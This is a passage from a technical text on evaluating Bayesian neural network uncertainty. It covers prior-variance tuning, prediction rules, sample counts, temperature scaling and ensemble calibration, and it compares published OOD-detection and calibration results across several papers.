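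Each ECE also needs a baseline for the error that chance alone would produce. This baseline can be simulated by randomly marking each test input correct or incorrect, with the probability of correct equal to the model's own confidence, and computing ECE from these outcomes with the same bins. The average over a few hundred repetitions estimates the ECE that the model would have if its confidence were exactly right.

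## Tuning, sampling and baselines in a fair comparison

Two research groups can train the same network on the same images with the same kind of approximate posterior and still publish different values for all four measures. The differences come from choices that papers often describe only in an appendix, such as the prior width, the prediction rule and the treatment of the baselines.

### What the prior variance does

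In a Laplace approximation, the prior variance $\gamma^2$ enters the covariance of the weights directly. If $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the negative log-likelihood on the training data, then

$$\Sigma = \left(H + \tfrac{1}{\gamma^2} I\right)^{-1}$$

The posterior variance in a direction with curvature $h$ is $1/(h + 1/\gamma^2)$, where $\gamma^2$ is the prior variance. A wider prior therefore increases the posterior variance a little where $h$ is large and a lot where $h$ is close to zero. Researchers often tune $\gamma^2$ after training, separately from the weight decay, so the mean logits stay the same.

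For example, suppose the cat-and-dog classifier's daylight logits depend on one uncertain weight with a curvature of 1, and its night logits on another with a curvature of 0.05. Both sets of logits have a derivative of 1 with respect to their weight. A prior variance of zero gives model A, the MAP network, and a very large one gives model C.

| Prior variance | Variance in daylight | Variance at night | Confidence in daylight | Confidence at night | NLL in daylight |
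|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.915 | 0.866 | 0.097 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.904 | 0.846 | 0.109 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 6.7 | 0.897 | 0.771 | 0.118 |
| Very large | 1 | 20 | 0.895 | 0.697 | 0.120 |

Confidence falls on both sets as the prior widens, so a researcher can get a wide range of out-of-distribution (OOD) confidences by choosing $\gamma^2$.

### Three ways to choose it

The most common method is to pick the $\gamma^2$ that gives the highest likelihood on held-out in-distribution (ID) data. In the example, this would give a prior variance of zero, because the network labels all four daylight photographs correctly and any variance raises the NLL. Kristiadi and colleagues objected in 2020 that this criterion uses only points close to the training data.

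A second method maximises the marginal likelihood $Z$, the probability of the training labels averaged over the prior. The Laplace approximation provides an estimate. With $w^*$ for the MAP weights and $h_i$ for the curvatures, it is

$$\ln Z \approx \ln p(D \mid w^*) - \frac{\|w^*\|^2}{2\gamma^2} - \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \ln\left(1 + \gamma^2 h_i\right)$$

The middle term penalises a prior so narrow that the trained weights would be improbable, and the last term penalises a wide one. Setting the derivative with respect to $\gamma^2$ to zero gives

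$$\gamma^2 = \frac{\|w^*\|^2}{N_{\text{eff}}}, \qquad N_{\text{eff}} = \sum_i \frac{\gamma^2 h_i}{1 + \gamma^2 h_i}$$

where $N_{\text{eff}}$ roughly counts the directions that the data determine. If the trained weights have a squared length of 500 and the data determine 1,000 directions, the chosen prior variance is 0.5. This method needs no validation set and no OOD data, so it can't leak information about the test. Daxberger and colleagues made it the default in their software library. They note that most other approximations provide no estimate of the marginal likelihood, which makes it hard to tune every method in a comparison this way.

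Kristiadi and colleagues proposed a third method, which adds the entropy $H$ of the predictions on a set of outliers $\tilde{x}_i$ to the validation loss. One chooses the $\gamma^2$ that minimises

$$-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \ln p(y_i \mid x_i, D) \;-\; \frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} H\left[p(y \mid \tilde{x}_i, D)\right]$$

They set $\lambda$ to 0.25. If the four night photographs in the example were the outliers, the objective would be 0.02 with no prior variance and −0.03 with a very wide prior. Tuning with this objective would therefore select model C, while tuning by validation likelihood would select model A for the same network and daylight photographs.

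### When tuning leaks the test condition

Tuning on outliers leaks information about the test when those outliers resemble the ones in the test. If a researcher tunes a model on night photographs and then reports that it has low confidence on other night photographs, the result mostly confirms that the tuning worked. Lee and Kang found the same problem in detectors fitted on the same OOD dataset used to test them.

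Kristiadi and colleagues used images of uniform noise as outliers for tuning, and one of their test sets was uniform noise multiplied by 2,000. Their tests on house numbers and scenes are cleaner because those images were not used for tuning. However, they fitted the temperature baseline on validation likelihood alone, so only the Bayesian methods benefited from the outliers. If they had tuned the baseline with the same entropy term, its temperature would probably have been higher and its confidence on the house numbers lower.

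Choosing among variants of a method can also leak information from the test data. Daxberger and colleagues reported both the library's default version of their Laplace approximation and the version they had found most robust under shift. For CIFAR-10, they compared variants by AUROC averaged over SVHN, LSUN and CIFAR-100, the same three datasets used in the final results table. The default version is therefore safer to compare with other methods.

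If 20 variants all have a true AUROC of 92.0, and each measurement has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.5, the best of the 20 will score about 92.9 on average. Reporting that score would overstate the variant's AUROC by about 0.9 points. Choosing the variant on one group of OOD datasets and reporting results on another avoids this bias.

Unequal tuning effort can also make a comparison unfair. Daxberger and colleagues used the settings recommended in the original papers for most baselines, but they tuned SWAG's learning rate with a grid search and a threshold on mean confidence. A baseline that keeps its recommended settings may perform worse on a new network than it would if tuned.

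### Training on outliers openly

The alternative is to make outliers part of the training data and say so. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2021), in *Being a Bit Frequentist Improves Bayesian Neural Networks*, argued that BNNs lagged behind the best non-Bayesian detectors because only the latter trained on outliers. They tested four ways of including outliers in Bayesian inference:

- Add an extra "none" class to the network and give all outliers that label.
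- Treat every label as a probability vector, with equal probabilities for outliers.
- Keep ordinary labels for ID data and use probability vectors only for outliers.
- Turn the loss of Outlier Exposure, the non-Bayesian method that trains for equal probabilities on outliers, into a likelihood.

The none class is the cleanest in Bayesian terms because it needs only the ordinary classification likelihood on a larger dataset. The training outliers were small ImageNet images, and neither training nor tuning used the OOD test sets. The table gives the false positive rate at 95% recall (FPR95, lower is better) for networks trained on CIFAR-10, averaged over six test sets.

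| Method | No outliers | Outlier Exposure loss | None class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 52.4 | 22.8 | – |
| Laplace approximation | 53.6 | 23.3 | 20.1 |
| Variational inference | 36.5 | 29.8 | 28.0 |
| Deep ensemble | 32.3 | – | 17.0 |

Training with outliers improved every method. A paper that compared the Laplace approximation with a none class (20.1) to an ensemble trained without outliers (32.3) would report a large Bayesian advantage, but the ensemble did better (17.0) when trained with the same outliers. With the Outlier Exposure loss, adding a posterior barely changed detection (22.8 without, 23.3 with) but improved calibration, reducing ECE on ordinary CIFAR-10 images from 13.2% to 8.8%.

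Good OOD scores from a Bayesian neural network trained on outliers are weak evidence of functional variance. This training changes the mean logits, and even a single network can learn to be unsure about unfamiliar images, so the uncertainty doesn't require disagreement between posterior samples. Kristiadi and colleagues still see a reason to keep the posterior, because a network trained with Outlier Exposure can remain overconfident far from both its training data and its outliers.

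Under covariate shift, the none-class variant had a worse ECE than the other three variants, because corrupted images look more like outliers and the network moves probability from the true classes to the extra one. Suitable outliers are hard to find in specialised fields such as medical imaging, but training on artificially blurred and scrambled images instead lowered the Laplace approximation's FPR95 on CIFAR-10 from 53.6 to 26.4.

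### From posterior to prediction

Once the posterior is fixed, one can average the predictions of networks sampled from it (Monte Carlo averaging). Alternatively, one can linearise the network and average the softmax over the resulting Gaussian logits, either by sampling or with the probit formula.

*Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization* (Immer, Korzepa and Bauer, 2020) explains why the choice matters so much for Laplace approximations. Practical versions usually replace the exact second derivatives of the loss with the generalised Gauss–Newton matrix, which omits the second derivatives of the network. Those derivatives are zero if the network is linear in its weights, so the resulting Gaussian is the posterior of the linearised model. Putting its samples into the original network therefore uses the linearised model's posterior to make predictions with a different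 model.

Their small example uses the function $5\tanh(wx + b)$ and data that step from class 0 to class 1 as $x$ increases. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) samples from the true posterior have only positive slopes $w$. The Laplace Gaussian is symmetric and extends to negative slopes, for which the original function steps the wrong way, so averaging over samples from this Gaussian flattens the predictions. The linearised rule replaces the function with its linear approximation in the weights around the MAP estimate, and its predictions closely resemble those of HMC.

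On CIFAR-10, the two rules gave these results with the same type of Kronecker-factored posterior. The AUROC was computed with SVHN as the OOD data and predictive entropy as the score.

| Method | Accuracy | NLL | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP network | 80.9% | 0.605 | 0.066 | 0.792 |
| Laplace, sampled networks | 21.7% | 2.114 | 0.095 | 0.689 |
| Laplace, linearised network | 81.4% | 0.601 | 0.084 | 0.843 |

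Of the five methods compared, the Laplace posterior had the best AUROC with the linearised rule and the worst with sampled networks. Immer and colleagues tuned the prior variance separately for each method, so the Gaussian posteriors in these two cases may have had different widths. On smaller problems, however, the linearised rule was better at every prior variance they tried.

The sampled version gets almost four in five images wrong, but its ECE is only about one point higher than the linearised version's because its confidence is low too. The ranking also depends on the dataset. With FMNIST as training data and MNIST as OOD data, sampled networks were badly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.411, but their AUROC of 0.945 was close to the best result, the linearised rule's 0.955, and well above the MAP network's 0.864.

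For a last-layer Laplace approximation, the mismatch disappears because the logits are already linear in the last layer's weights, which leaves only the choice of how to average softmax over the Gaussian. Daxberger and colleagues found the probit formula best overall for the last-layer version, though sampling was sometimes better for OOD detection. They also warn that linearised prediction has no theoretical justification for SWAG, variational inference or ensembles. One prediction rule therefore can't fairly be applied to every method, but a comparison can state the rule used for each and test a Laplace approximation with more than one.

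### Too few samples inflate NLL and confidence

Monte Carlo averaging estimates the predictive probability $p$ of the true label by the mean $\hat{p}_S$ of $S$ sampled probabilities. The estimate is right on average, but its logarithm is not. The function $-\ln$ is convex, so by Jensen's inequality its average value is at least its value at the average:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\ln \hat{p}_S\right] \;\ge\; -\ln \mathbb{E}\left[\hat{p}_S\right] = -\ln p$$

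A Taylor expansion gives the approximate size of the excess for large $S$:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\ln \hat{p}_S\right] + \ln p \;\approx\; \frac{\operatorname{Var}(p_s)}{2\,S\,p^2}$$

where $p_s$ is the probability from one sampled network. The excess shrinks in proportion to $1/S$ and grows with the disagreement between the networks.

Confidence has the same problem, because the maximum of several probabilities is also convex. Both effects appear in the earlier example of a photograph for which half of the sampled networks had a cat logit of 5 and half had a logit of −5. The table gives results averaged over repeated draws, assuming the animal is a cat.

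| Samples | NLL | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.51 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 1.60 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| 30 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Unlimited | 0.69 | 0.50 |

With ten samples, confidence is still 12 points too high. For the daylight cat, whose four logits were nearly equal, even one sample gives almost the exact confidence. Using too few samples therefore hurts a method's results most where its functional variance is largest, and can hide the pattern the evaluation is meant to detect.

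In *Are Ensembles Getting Better All the Time?*, Mattei and Garreau (2023) prove that averaging more interchangeable predictions never raises the expected loss if the loss is convex. This covers NLL and the Brier score but not accuracy. It also doesn't cover ECE, which isn't an average of losses on single images. When they used Monte Carlo dropout to tell melanomas from harmless skin lesions, NLL fell steadily as they added samples, while overall accuracy showed no clear trend. Accuracy improved on images that the average of unlimited samples would classify correctly and got worse on the others.

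According to Daxberger and colleagues, 10 or 20 samples are standard for BNNs. Sample sizes also differ within papers. In Kristiadi and colleagues' 2020 experiments, the last-layer version used 100 samples where it needed sampling, while the versions covering all layers used 20. A simple check is to double the number of samples and see whether the scores change by more than the differences between methods.

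The score of a deep ensemble of five networks needs no correction, because the five networks are the whole method, although a larger ensemble would have a lower expected NLL. If the purpose is to compare predictors that use the same amount of compute, the BNN should also use five samples. A claim about the posterior requires enough samples for the BNN's scores to stabilize.

### Give every method its own temperature

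A network can have a poor NLL just because its logits have the wrong overall scale. Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, argue that comparing log-likelihoods without first fitting a temperature can produce an arbitrary ranking. On ImageNet, giving each ensemble member a randomly cropped copy of the image raised accuracy but worsened the ensemble's log-likelihood. With a temperature fitted to both versions, the one with cropped images had the better log-likelihood.

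The calibrated log-likelihood is the log-likelihood at each method's own best temperature. On this measure, the advantage of variational inference, Laplace approximations, SWAG and dropout over ordinary networks shrank considerably. On several architectures, ordinary networks matched all of these except SWAG. Functional variance that is the same for every input acts like a temperature, so tuning the temperature removes that part of a BNN's advantage and leaves the part that comes from variance that differs between inputs.

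Ashukha and colleagues split the test set in half at random instead of using a separate validation set. They fitted the temperature on one half, measured on the other, swapped the halves, and averaged over five random splits. They studied only ID data. The procedure would be a mistake on shifted images because it would fit the temperature to the shift. In the running example, the best temperature for the night photographs is infinite because the two mislabelled dogs have larger logits in total than the two cats. Models A, B and C would then all have an NLL of 0.69. The temperature should be fitted on ID validation data and stay fixed for every shifted set, as in David's 2025 comparison on corrupted CIFAR-100 images.

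A reasonable objection to reporting only corrected scores is that some users have no validation data to spare, so they benefit from a model that is well calibrated without any fitting. The scores before and after fitting are both informative, and reporting both takes little extra work.

### Temperatures for ensembles

Calibrating each ensemble member separately doesn't calibrate the ensemble. Suppose five two-class networks are each right 80% of the time, always with a confidence of 0.8, and make independent errors. Their averaged prediction is right 94% of the time, but its mean confidence is only 0.69. Real networks make similar mistakes, so the gap between accuracy and confidence is smaller.

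Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025), in *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, cite earlier work by Wu and Gales that found such underconfidence, and test fitting one temperature to the averaged prediction as a remedy. They used ensembles of four networks for images and graphs and eight for tables and text. On CIFAR-10, giving each member its own temperature improved the members' calibration but worsened the ensemble's ECE. A joint temperature improved ECE on images, tables and text but could worsen it on graphs, and the gains were often modest. Applying the temperature after averaging instead of before gave similar results and never changes the predicted class.

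How researchers tune an ensemble matters less, but it can still weaken the baseline. Researchers usually choose the weight decay that suits a single network, but Fredsgaard and Schmidt found that the best value for the ensemble was often lower. On CIFAR-10, tuning for the ensemble reduced NLL from 0.129 to 0.127 and ECE from 0.009 to 0.006. Holding out 1–5% of the data for validation usually worked best, because larger validation sets left too little data for training.

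Every comparison should report ensemble size. Ashukha and colleagues score a method by its deep ensemble equivalent, the smallest number of independently trained networks whose ensemble matches the method's calibrated log-likelihood. Many popular methods needed dozens of samples to match an ensemble of a few networks. Methods that stay around a single solution, such as dropout, variational inference and the Laplace approximation, did worst.

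### Accuracy, repeated runs and intervals

Ashukha and colleagues found that log-likelihood had a correlation with accuracy of 0.86 before calibration and above 0.95 after it. AUROC also tends to rise with accuracy. If two methods differ in in-distribution accuracy by more than the variation between training runs, differences in their other scores could come from better classification. The easiest solution is to build both methods on the same trained network. Where that is impossible, researchers can choose training settings that give similar accuracy or show how the scores vary with accuracy.

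Error bars should include the variation between training runs. Kristiadi and colleagues (2021) averaged over five prediction runs, and many of their reported error bars for accuracy were 0.0. Repeating the predictions captures the randomness of posterior sampling, but retraining the network from a new random start usually changes the results more.

Methods that start from the same trained network allow a paired comparison, which is much more precise. Here are invented AUROC values for five training runs:

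| Training run | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP network | 90.5 | 91.2 | 92.0 | 92.6 | 93.2 | 91.9 |
| Laplace approximation | 90.9 | 91.5 | 92.5 | 92.9 | 93.7 | 92.3 |
| Difference | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The separate 95% intervals are about ±1.3 and ±1.4, so they overlap almost entirely. The interval for the difference is 0.4 ± 0.12, which excludes zero. With five runs, a 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors on each side instead of the usual 1.96, because the standard deviation is estimated. Repeated runs take a lot of compute for deep ensembles, since five runs of a five-member ensemble require training 25 networks.

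### Reporting checklist

- List every dataset that influenced the prior variance, the temperature or the choice of variant, and keep these apart from the OOD test sets.
- Give the prior variance and the criterion that selected it. If the criterion used outliers, fit the baseline's temperature with the same outliers.
- State how many variants and settings the search covered for each method, including the baselines.
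- If a method trained on outliers, train the ordinary network and the ensemble on them too.
- Name the prediction rule: sampled networks, linearised network with sampled logits, or probit formula.
- Give the number of posterior samples, and show that doubling it doesn't change the ranking.
- Include a MAP network with a temperature fitted on ID validation data, and keep that temperature fixed under shift.
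- Include a deep ensemble, with its size and the way its weight decay and temperature were chosen.
- Report NLL and ECE for every method before and after fitting its own temperature.
- Report accuracy on the ID test set and on each shifted set next to the other scores.
- Train each method at least five times, and give intervals for the paired differences on each dataset.

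## Reading the four results together

The four results are most useful side by side, because a method that looks good on one measure for the wrong reason often looks ordinary on another. The night photographs in the running example have correct labels, so all four measures apply to them.

### The running example in one table

The table also includes a version of model A with a temperature of 100, which divides every logit by 100, and a version of model C with a temperature of 0.2, which multiplies the logits behind its averaged probabilities by five.

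| | Model A | Model B | Model C | A, temperature 100 | C, temperature 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence, night | 0.866 | 0.745 | 0.697 | 0.507 | 0.915 |
| AUROC, daylight against night | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.875 | 0.625 | 0.875 |
| NLL, night | 1.54 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 2.41 |
| One-bin ECE, night | 0.366 | 0.245 | 0.197 | 0.007 | 0.415 |
| Mean confidence, daylight | 0.915 | 0.792 | 0.895 | 0.508 | 0.996 |
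| NLL, daylight | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.68 | 0.004 |

Model A with a temperature of 100 has the best confidence, NLL and ECE on the night photographs, but it is useless because it gives every photograph a probability of about one half, including the daylight cats that the original network recognised with near certainty. The problem is visible in the AUROC, which stays at 0.625 because dividing by a constant does not reorder the photographs, and in the daylight NLL, which rises from 0.10 to 0.68.

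Model C with a temperature of 0.2 has the opposite problem. It ties with model C for the best AUROC, but its confidence, NLL and ECE at night are the worst in the table, because it assigns a probability close to 1 to "cat" for the dogs it mislabels. Its daylight NLL is excellent, since it labels all four daylight photographs correctly, so the usual test set would not reveal the problem.

AUROC therefore detects a change in confidence that is the same everywhere, and the other three metrics detect confidence that is too high on the shifted inputs. None of the four shows why a model scored well. A single network with a temperature of 1.18 in daylight and 2.98 at night would reproduce every number in model C's column without any functional variance.

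### Common patterns and their causes

The next table lists combinations of the four results that often appear when a paper compares a Bayesian method with the MAP network. A difference counts as a change only if it is larger than the variation between training runs.

| Change from the MAP network | Likely cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| OOD confidence falls, AUROC stays the same | Similar softening on all inputs | Confidence on ID test data |
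| OOD confidence and AUROC both fall | Underfitting, for example from a posterior that is too wide | ID accuracy |
| AUROC rises, ID NLL and ECE get worse | Better ranking, but probabilities that are too soft or too sharp overall | Signed ECE, and NLL after fitting a temperature |
| NLL under shift falls, ECE stays the same | Higher accuracy | Accuracy on the shifted images |
| ECE under shift falls, NLL stays the same or rises | Softer probabilities that separate the classes less well | Accuracy and Brier score |
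| AUROC rises, NLL and ECE on corrupted images get worse | The network treats any unusual image as unknown | Whether training used outliers |
| AUROC rises, ID scores stay the same | More functional variance on OOD inputs than on ID inputs | A temperature-scaled network, and AUROC with mutual information |

In the third row, signed ECE shows which way to correct the probabilities. The table lists only the most likely causes. AUROC can also rise, for instance, because a different training procedure produced better mean logits.

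### Results from 2021 on CIFAR-10

The table gives the CIFAR-10 results of Daxberger and colleagues, averaged over their three OOD datasets, with the changes from the MAP network in brackets.

| Method | Mean confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| MAP network | 76.1 | 92.1 |
| Deep ensemble | 65.4 (−10.7) | 94.0 (+1.9) |
| Variational inference | 58.8 (−17.3) | 88.7 (−3.4) |
| Cyclical stochastic-gradient HMC | 69.4 (−6.7) | 90.6 (−1.5) |
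| SWAG | 68.1 (−8.0) | 91.3 (−0.8) |
| Last-layer Laplace, default | 69.0 (−7.1) | 92.2 (+0.1) |
| Last-layer Laplace, most robust variant | 55.7 (−20.4) | 92.4 (+0.3) |

All six methods lower confidence, but only the ensemble raises AUROC by more than the reported error of about half a point. Variational inference and cyclical stochastic-gradient HMC lower both confidence and AUROC. The likely cause is weaker classification, since Daxberger and colleagues note that these two methods were less accurate than the MAP network.

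The robust Laplace variant fits the first row of the pattern table. It has the lowest confidence of all, 20 points below the MAP network, with nearly the same AUROC. The separate results for each test set point the same way:

| Change from the MAP network | SVHN | LSUN | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence, deep ensemble | −14.7 | −8.7 | −8.5 |
| AUROC, deep ensemble | +3.6 | +0.8 | +1.3 |
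| Confidence, robust Laplace variant | −19.5 | −21.3 | −20.3 |
| AUROC, robust Laplace variant | +0.1 | +0.5 | +0.1 |

The Laplace variant lowers confidence by about 20 points on every set, whether the images resemble the training data (CIFAR-100) or not (SVHN). If functional variance grew with distance from the training data, the drops should be larger on the far sets. This is only a rough check, because the drop also depends on the size of the mean logits. The ensemble lowers confidence most on SVHN, which is also where its AUROC improves most.

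The shifted-image results are consistent with this. The same Laplace variant had the best NLL and ECE on corrupted images, but Daxberger and colleagues acknowledge that its calibration was slightly worse on ordinary test images. Model B behaves the same way. On the WILDS datasets, last-layer Laplace was much better calibrated than the MAP network but only matched temperature scaling. The CIFAR-10 table has no temperature-scaled row, so we can't tell how much of the 20-point drop temperature scaling alone would have achieved.

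### Equal likelihood, different AUROC

A smaller experiment in the same paper compares three versions of the Laplace covariance, each with a small convolutional network trained on FMNIST. The diagonal version ignores all correlations between weights. The Kronecker version keeps correlations within each layer in a compressed form, and the full version keeps all of them. The log-likelihood is for the ordinary test set, and higher values are better. The AUROC is an average over EMNIST, MNIST and KMNIST.

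| Covariance | Test log-likelihood | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal | −0.302 | 0.894 | 0.832 |
| Kronecker | −0.282 | 0.899 | 0.836 |
| Full | −0.285 | 0.898 | 0.876 |

The Kronecker and full versions have the same accuracy and likelihood within error, but their AUROCs differ by four points, about eight times the standard error of the difference. The additional correlations in the full version changed how uncertain the network was about unfamiliar images. Daxberger and colleagues summarise the Kronecker version as performing similarly to the full one at half the prediction time, which is true near the training data but not on unfamiliar images.

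This is stronger evidence about functional variance than the drop in confidence on CIFAR-10, because equal accuracy rules out the most common alternative explanation. However, the three networks may also have different mean logits, because Daxberger and colleagues tuned the prior during training using each version's own estimate of the marginal likelihood.

### Results from 2023 on the same test sets

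Uppal and colleagues tested another method on the same three test sets. It trains a second network to turn random noise into the classifier's weights, which allows the weights to be correlated across all layers.

| Method | Mean confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| MAP network | 81.40 | 86.73 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 74.71 | 87.50 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 53.6 | 89.03 |
| Deep ensemble | 67.17 | 89.61 |
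| Uppal and colleagues' method | 43.47 | 91.83 |

Last-layer Laplace is almost 14 points less confident than the deep ensemble on the OOD images, but their AUROCs are within about one standard error of each other. Laplace is probably much less confident on the ID images too, though the table does not include ID confidence. Ranking the two by OOD confidence would clearly favour Laplace, while AUROC slightly favours the ensemble.

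The new method's low confidence agrees with its AUROC, which is five points above the MAP network's. Nearly all the methods had about 91.5% accuracy, though mean-field variational inference reached 88.2%. Softening all predictions uniformly could explain the low confidence but probably not the whole gain in AUROC. With ten classes, temperature scaling can raise AUROC somewhat, so a temperature-scaled baseline would have made the case stronger.

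The appendix contains a clear example of underfitting. For MNIST, Uppal and colleagues tried a Laplace approximation over all the weights and made predictions by sampling whole networks without linearising them. This method had by far the lowest mean confidence on OOD data, 22.4, which would make it the best in the paper by that measure alone, but its AUROC was only 59.6. Uppal and colleagues explain that the approximation is crude and produces poor samples.

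They also tried a linearised Laplace approximation over all the weights, with a Kronecker-factored curvature matrix instead of the low-rank one in the sampled version. It had a confidence of 52.6 and an AUROC of 97.6, against 55.0 and 97.9 for the new method. The linearised method also had slightly better NLL and ECE on rotated digits. On MNIST, the more flexible posterior had no clear advantage over a good Gaussian one.

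### Why the same baseline scores 92.1 and 86.7

The MAP network has an AUROC of 92.1 in the 2021 paper and 86.7 in the 2023 paper. The architecture and the test sets do not explain the gap, because they are the same in both papers. The training does differ:

| | Daxberger and colleagues | Uppal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Optimiser | SGD with Nesterov momentum | NAdam |
| Initial learning rate | 0.1 | 0.00078 |
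| Epochs | 100 | 200 |
| Weight decay | 0.0005 | 0.0001 |
| AUROC, MAP network | 92.1 | 86.7 |
| AUROC, deep ensemble | 94.0 | 89.6 |
| AUROC, variational inference | 88.7 | 87.5 |

The published results don't show which of these differences matters most. Weight decay also matters in principle, because it corresponds to the prior. Taken at face value, a weight decay five times smaller means a prior variance five times larger, so the two papers approximate different posteriors.

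The two MAP networks differ by 5.4 points, more than any method gains over its own baseline in either table. The new method had the best AUROC in the 2023 paper, 91.8, beating every baseline trained under the same conditions. That is slightly below the ordinary network's AUROC in the 2021 paper, so comparing the two numbers directly would wrongly suggest that the method has no value.

Gains over the baseline are easier to compare, but they also depend on how good the baseline is. The ensemble gained 1.9 points over the stronger MAP network and 2.9 over the weaker one. As a share of the distance to a perfect AUROC of 100, these gains are nearly equal, at 24% and 22%. The Laplace results still differ on this measure, since the best last-layer version closed 4% of the distance in 2021 and 17% in 2023. Variational inference had a lower AUROC than the MAP network in one paper and a higher one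 in the other.

On MNIST the two papers agree much more closely. The MAP network's AUROC is 96.5 in one and 96.3 in the other, and the ensemble's is 97.5 in both. Scores this close to the maximum of 100 are easier to reproduce but also separate the methods less.

Some tables combine results from different papers. For CIFAR-100, Uppal and colleagues copied the results for the MAP network, mean-field variational inference and the ensemble from a 2021 paper by Nado and colleagues, and trained only their own method. Its NLL was 0.1 lower than the copied MAP network's, with a standard deviation of 0.08 over three runs. Differences in training procedure could explain a gap of that size, so it is weaker evidence than the CIFAR-10 results, where they trained every method themselves.

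### Image classification with temperature scaling in the table

David's results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 include the temperature baseline that the earlier tables lack. The NLL and ECE are measured on the CIFAR-100 test set. The AUROC uses SVHN as the out-of-distribution data and predictive entropy as the score. Each value is an average over five training runs.

| Method | Accuracy | NLL | ECE | AUROC |
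|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP network | 0.743 | 1.040 | 0.096 | 0.849 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.743 | 0.960 | 0.028 | 0.870 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.779 | 0.805 | 0.017 | 0.862 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.742 | 0.953 | 0.048 | 0.780 |
| Last-layer linearised Laplace | 0.739 | 1.492 | 0.368 | 0.903 |
| Tubular Laplace | 0.744 | 0.951 | 0.013 | 0.867 |

Last-layer Laplace has the best AUROC and by far the worst NLL and ECE. Overconfidence can contribute at most the error rate, 0.261, to its ECE of 0.368, so at least 0.107 must come from underconfidence. If the network is underconfident in every bin, its mean confidence on ordinary test images is its accuracy minus its ECE, 0.739 − 0.368, or about 0.37.

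Such a soft network can have a higher AUROC without any useful functional variance, because temperature also changes the ranking when there are 100 classes. Temperature scaling already raised AUROC from 0.849 to 0.870. The right control would be a MAP network with its temperature raised to match the Laplace network's mean confidence of about 0.37.

The Laplace result also depends on how David chose the prior. The version in the table uses the marginal likelihood, which made Laplace the best detector but gave very poor probabilities. When he chose the prior by validation NLL, it was so narrow that the method was practically the same as the ordinary MAP network.

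Monte Carlo dropout and tubular Laplace have almost the same NLL, but their AUROCs are nine points apart. Tubular Laplace has the best ECE, but its AUROC only matches that of temperature scaling. Its advantage is therefore in calibration on ordinary images, and the SVHN result is no evidence that functional variance improves detection beyond what temperature scaling achieves with a single constant.

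On corrupted images, temperature scaling and tubular Laplace had the same ECE, but temperature scaling had the lower NLL, 2.390 against 2.464. The ensemble had almost the same ECE as they did and an even lower NLL, 2.292, probably because it classified more images correctly. Its accuracy was 0.509, against about 0.47 for the others.

David also measured functional variance directly, as the variance of the class probabilities, for networks pretrained on CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned on a small amount of CIFAR-10 data. Sampling along the whole path through weight space gave an average variance of 0.0023, compared with 0.0009 for sampling around the best single point on it. Despite this difference, the NLL on these test images was 0.647 in both cases, and the ECE was similar, at 0.017 and 0.019 respectively.

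### Medical records, movie reviews and air quality

Most of the evidence so far comes from small images. *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (Toure and Stephens, 2026) tests a variational method on other kinds of data. The method writes each weight matrix as a product of two thin matrices and learns a distribution over their entries, so weights that depend on the same entry are correlated.

The first dataset, MIMIC-III, contains intensive-care records, and the task is to predict whether a patient dies. The training data are from adults and the OOD data are from newborns. For the second dataset, SST-2, a small transformer is trained to predict whether a movie review is positive, with news articles as OOD data. The NLL is computed on ID test data, and the OOD score is mutual information.

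| Method | NLL, MIMIC-III | OOD AUROC, MIMIC-III | NLL, SST-2 | OOD AUROC, SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.284 | 0.500 | 0.490 | 0.500 |
| Deep ensemble of five | 0.300 | 0.738 | 0.434 | 0.657 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 0.401 | 0.770 | 0.552 | 0.622 |
| Low-rank variational inference | 0.433 | 0.802 | 0.527 | 0.640 |

The single network would get an AUROC of 0.5 however good it was, because mutual information is always zero for one network and all inputs tie. Ranking its inputs by confidence would have been a fairer baseline. Without that baseline, the table doesn't show whether any of the Bayesian methods detects newborns or news articles better than an ordinary network.

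On the medical data, the low-rank method has the best OOD AUROC and the worst NLL of the four. Toure and Stephens interpret this as a trade-off between calibration and OOD detection, but rescaling the predicted probabilities with a correction fitted on validation data might remove much of the apparent trade-off without greatly affecting the OOD ranking. Only 8.4% of the patients died, and a model that gave every patient this probability would have an NLL of 0.288. Every method except the single network has a worse NLL than that, even though all four rank patients well by risk of death, with an AUROC of about 0.9, so the other three must have badly scaled probabilities.

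On the movie reviews there was no trade-off, since the ensemble was best on both measures. Mean-field variational inference had the worst NLL and the lowest OOD AUROC of the three methods with more than one network, and its accuracy was 0.752, compared with 0.806 for the low-rank method and 0.825 for the ensemble.

A third experiment resembles the FMNIST comparison. Toure and Stephens trained recurrent networks to forecast air pollution in Beijing and used data from Guangzhou, which has a subtropical climate, as OOD data. The mean-field and low-rank methods were nearly identical on Beijing data:

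| Method | Mean absolute error | Calibration error | Share of true values inside the predicted interval | OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-field | 10.55 | 0.111 | 0.788 | 0.492 |
| Low-rank | 10.63 | 0.114 | 0.790 | 0.710 |
| Deep ensemble | 10.45 | 0.317 | 0.310 | 0.730 |

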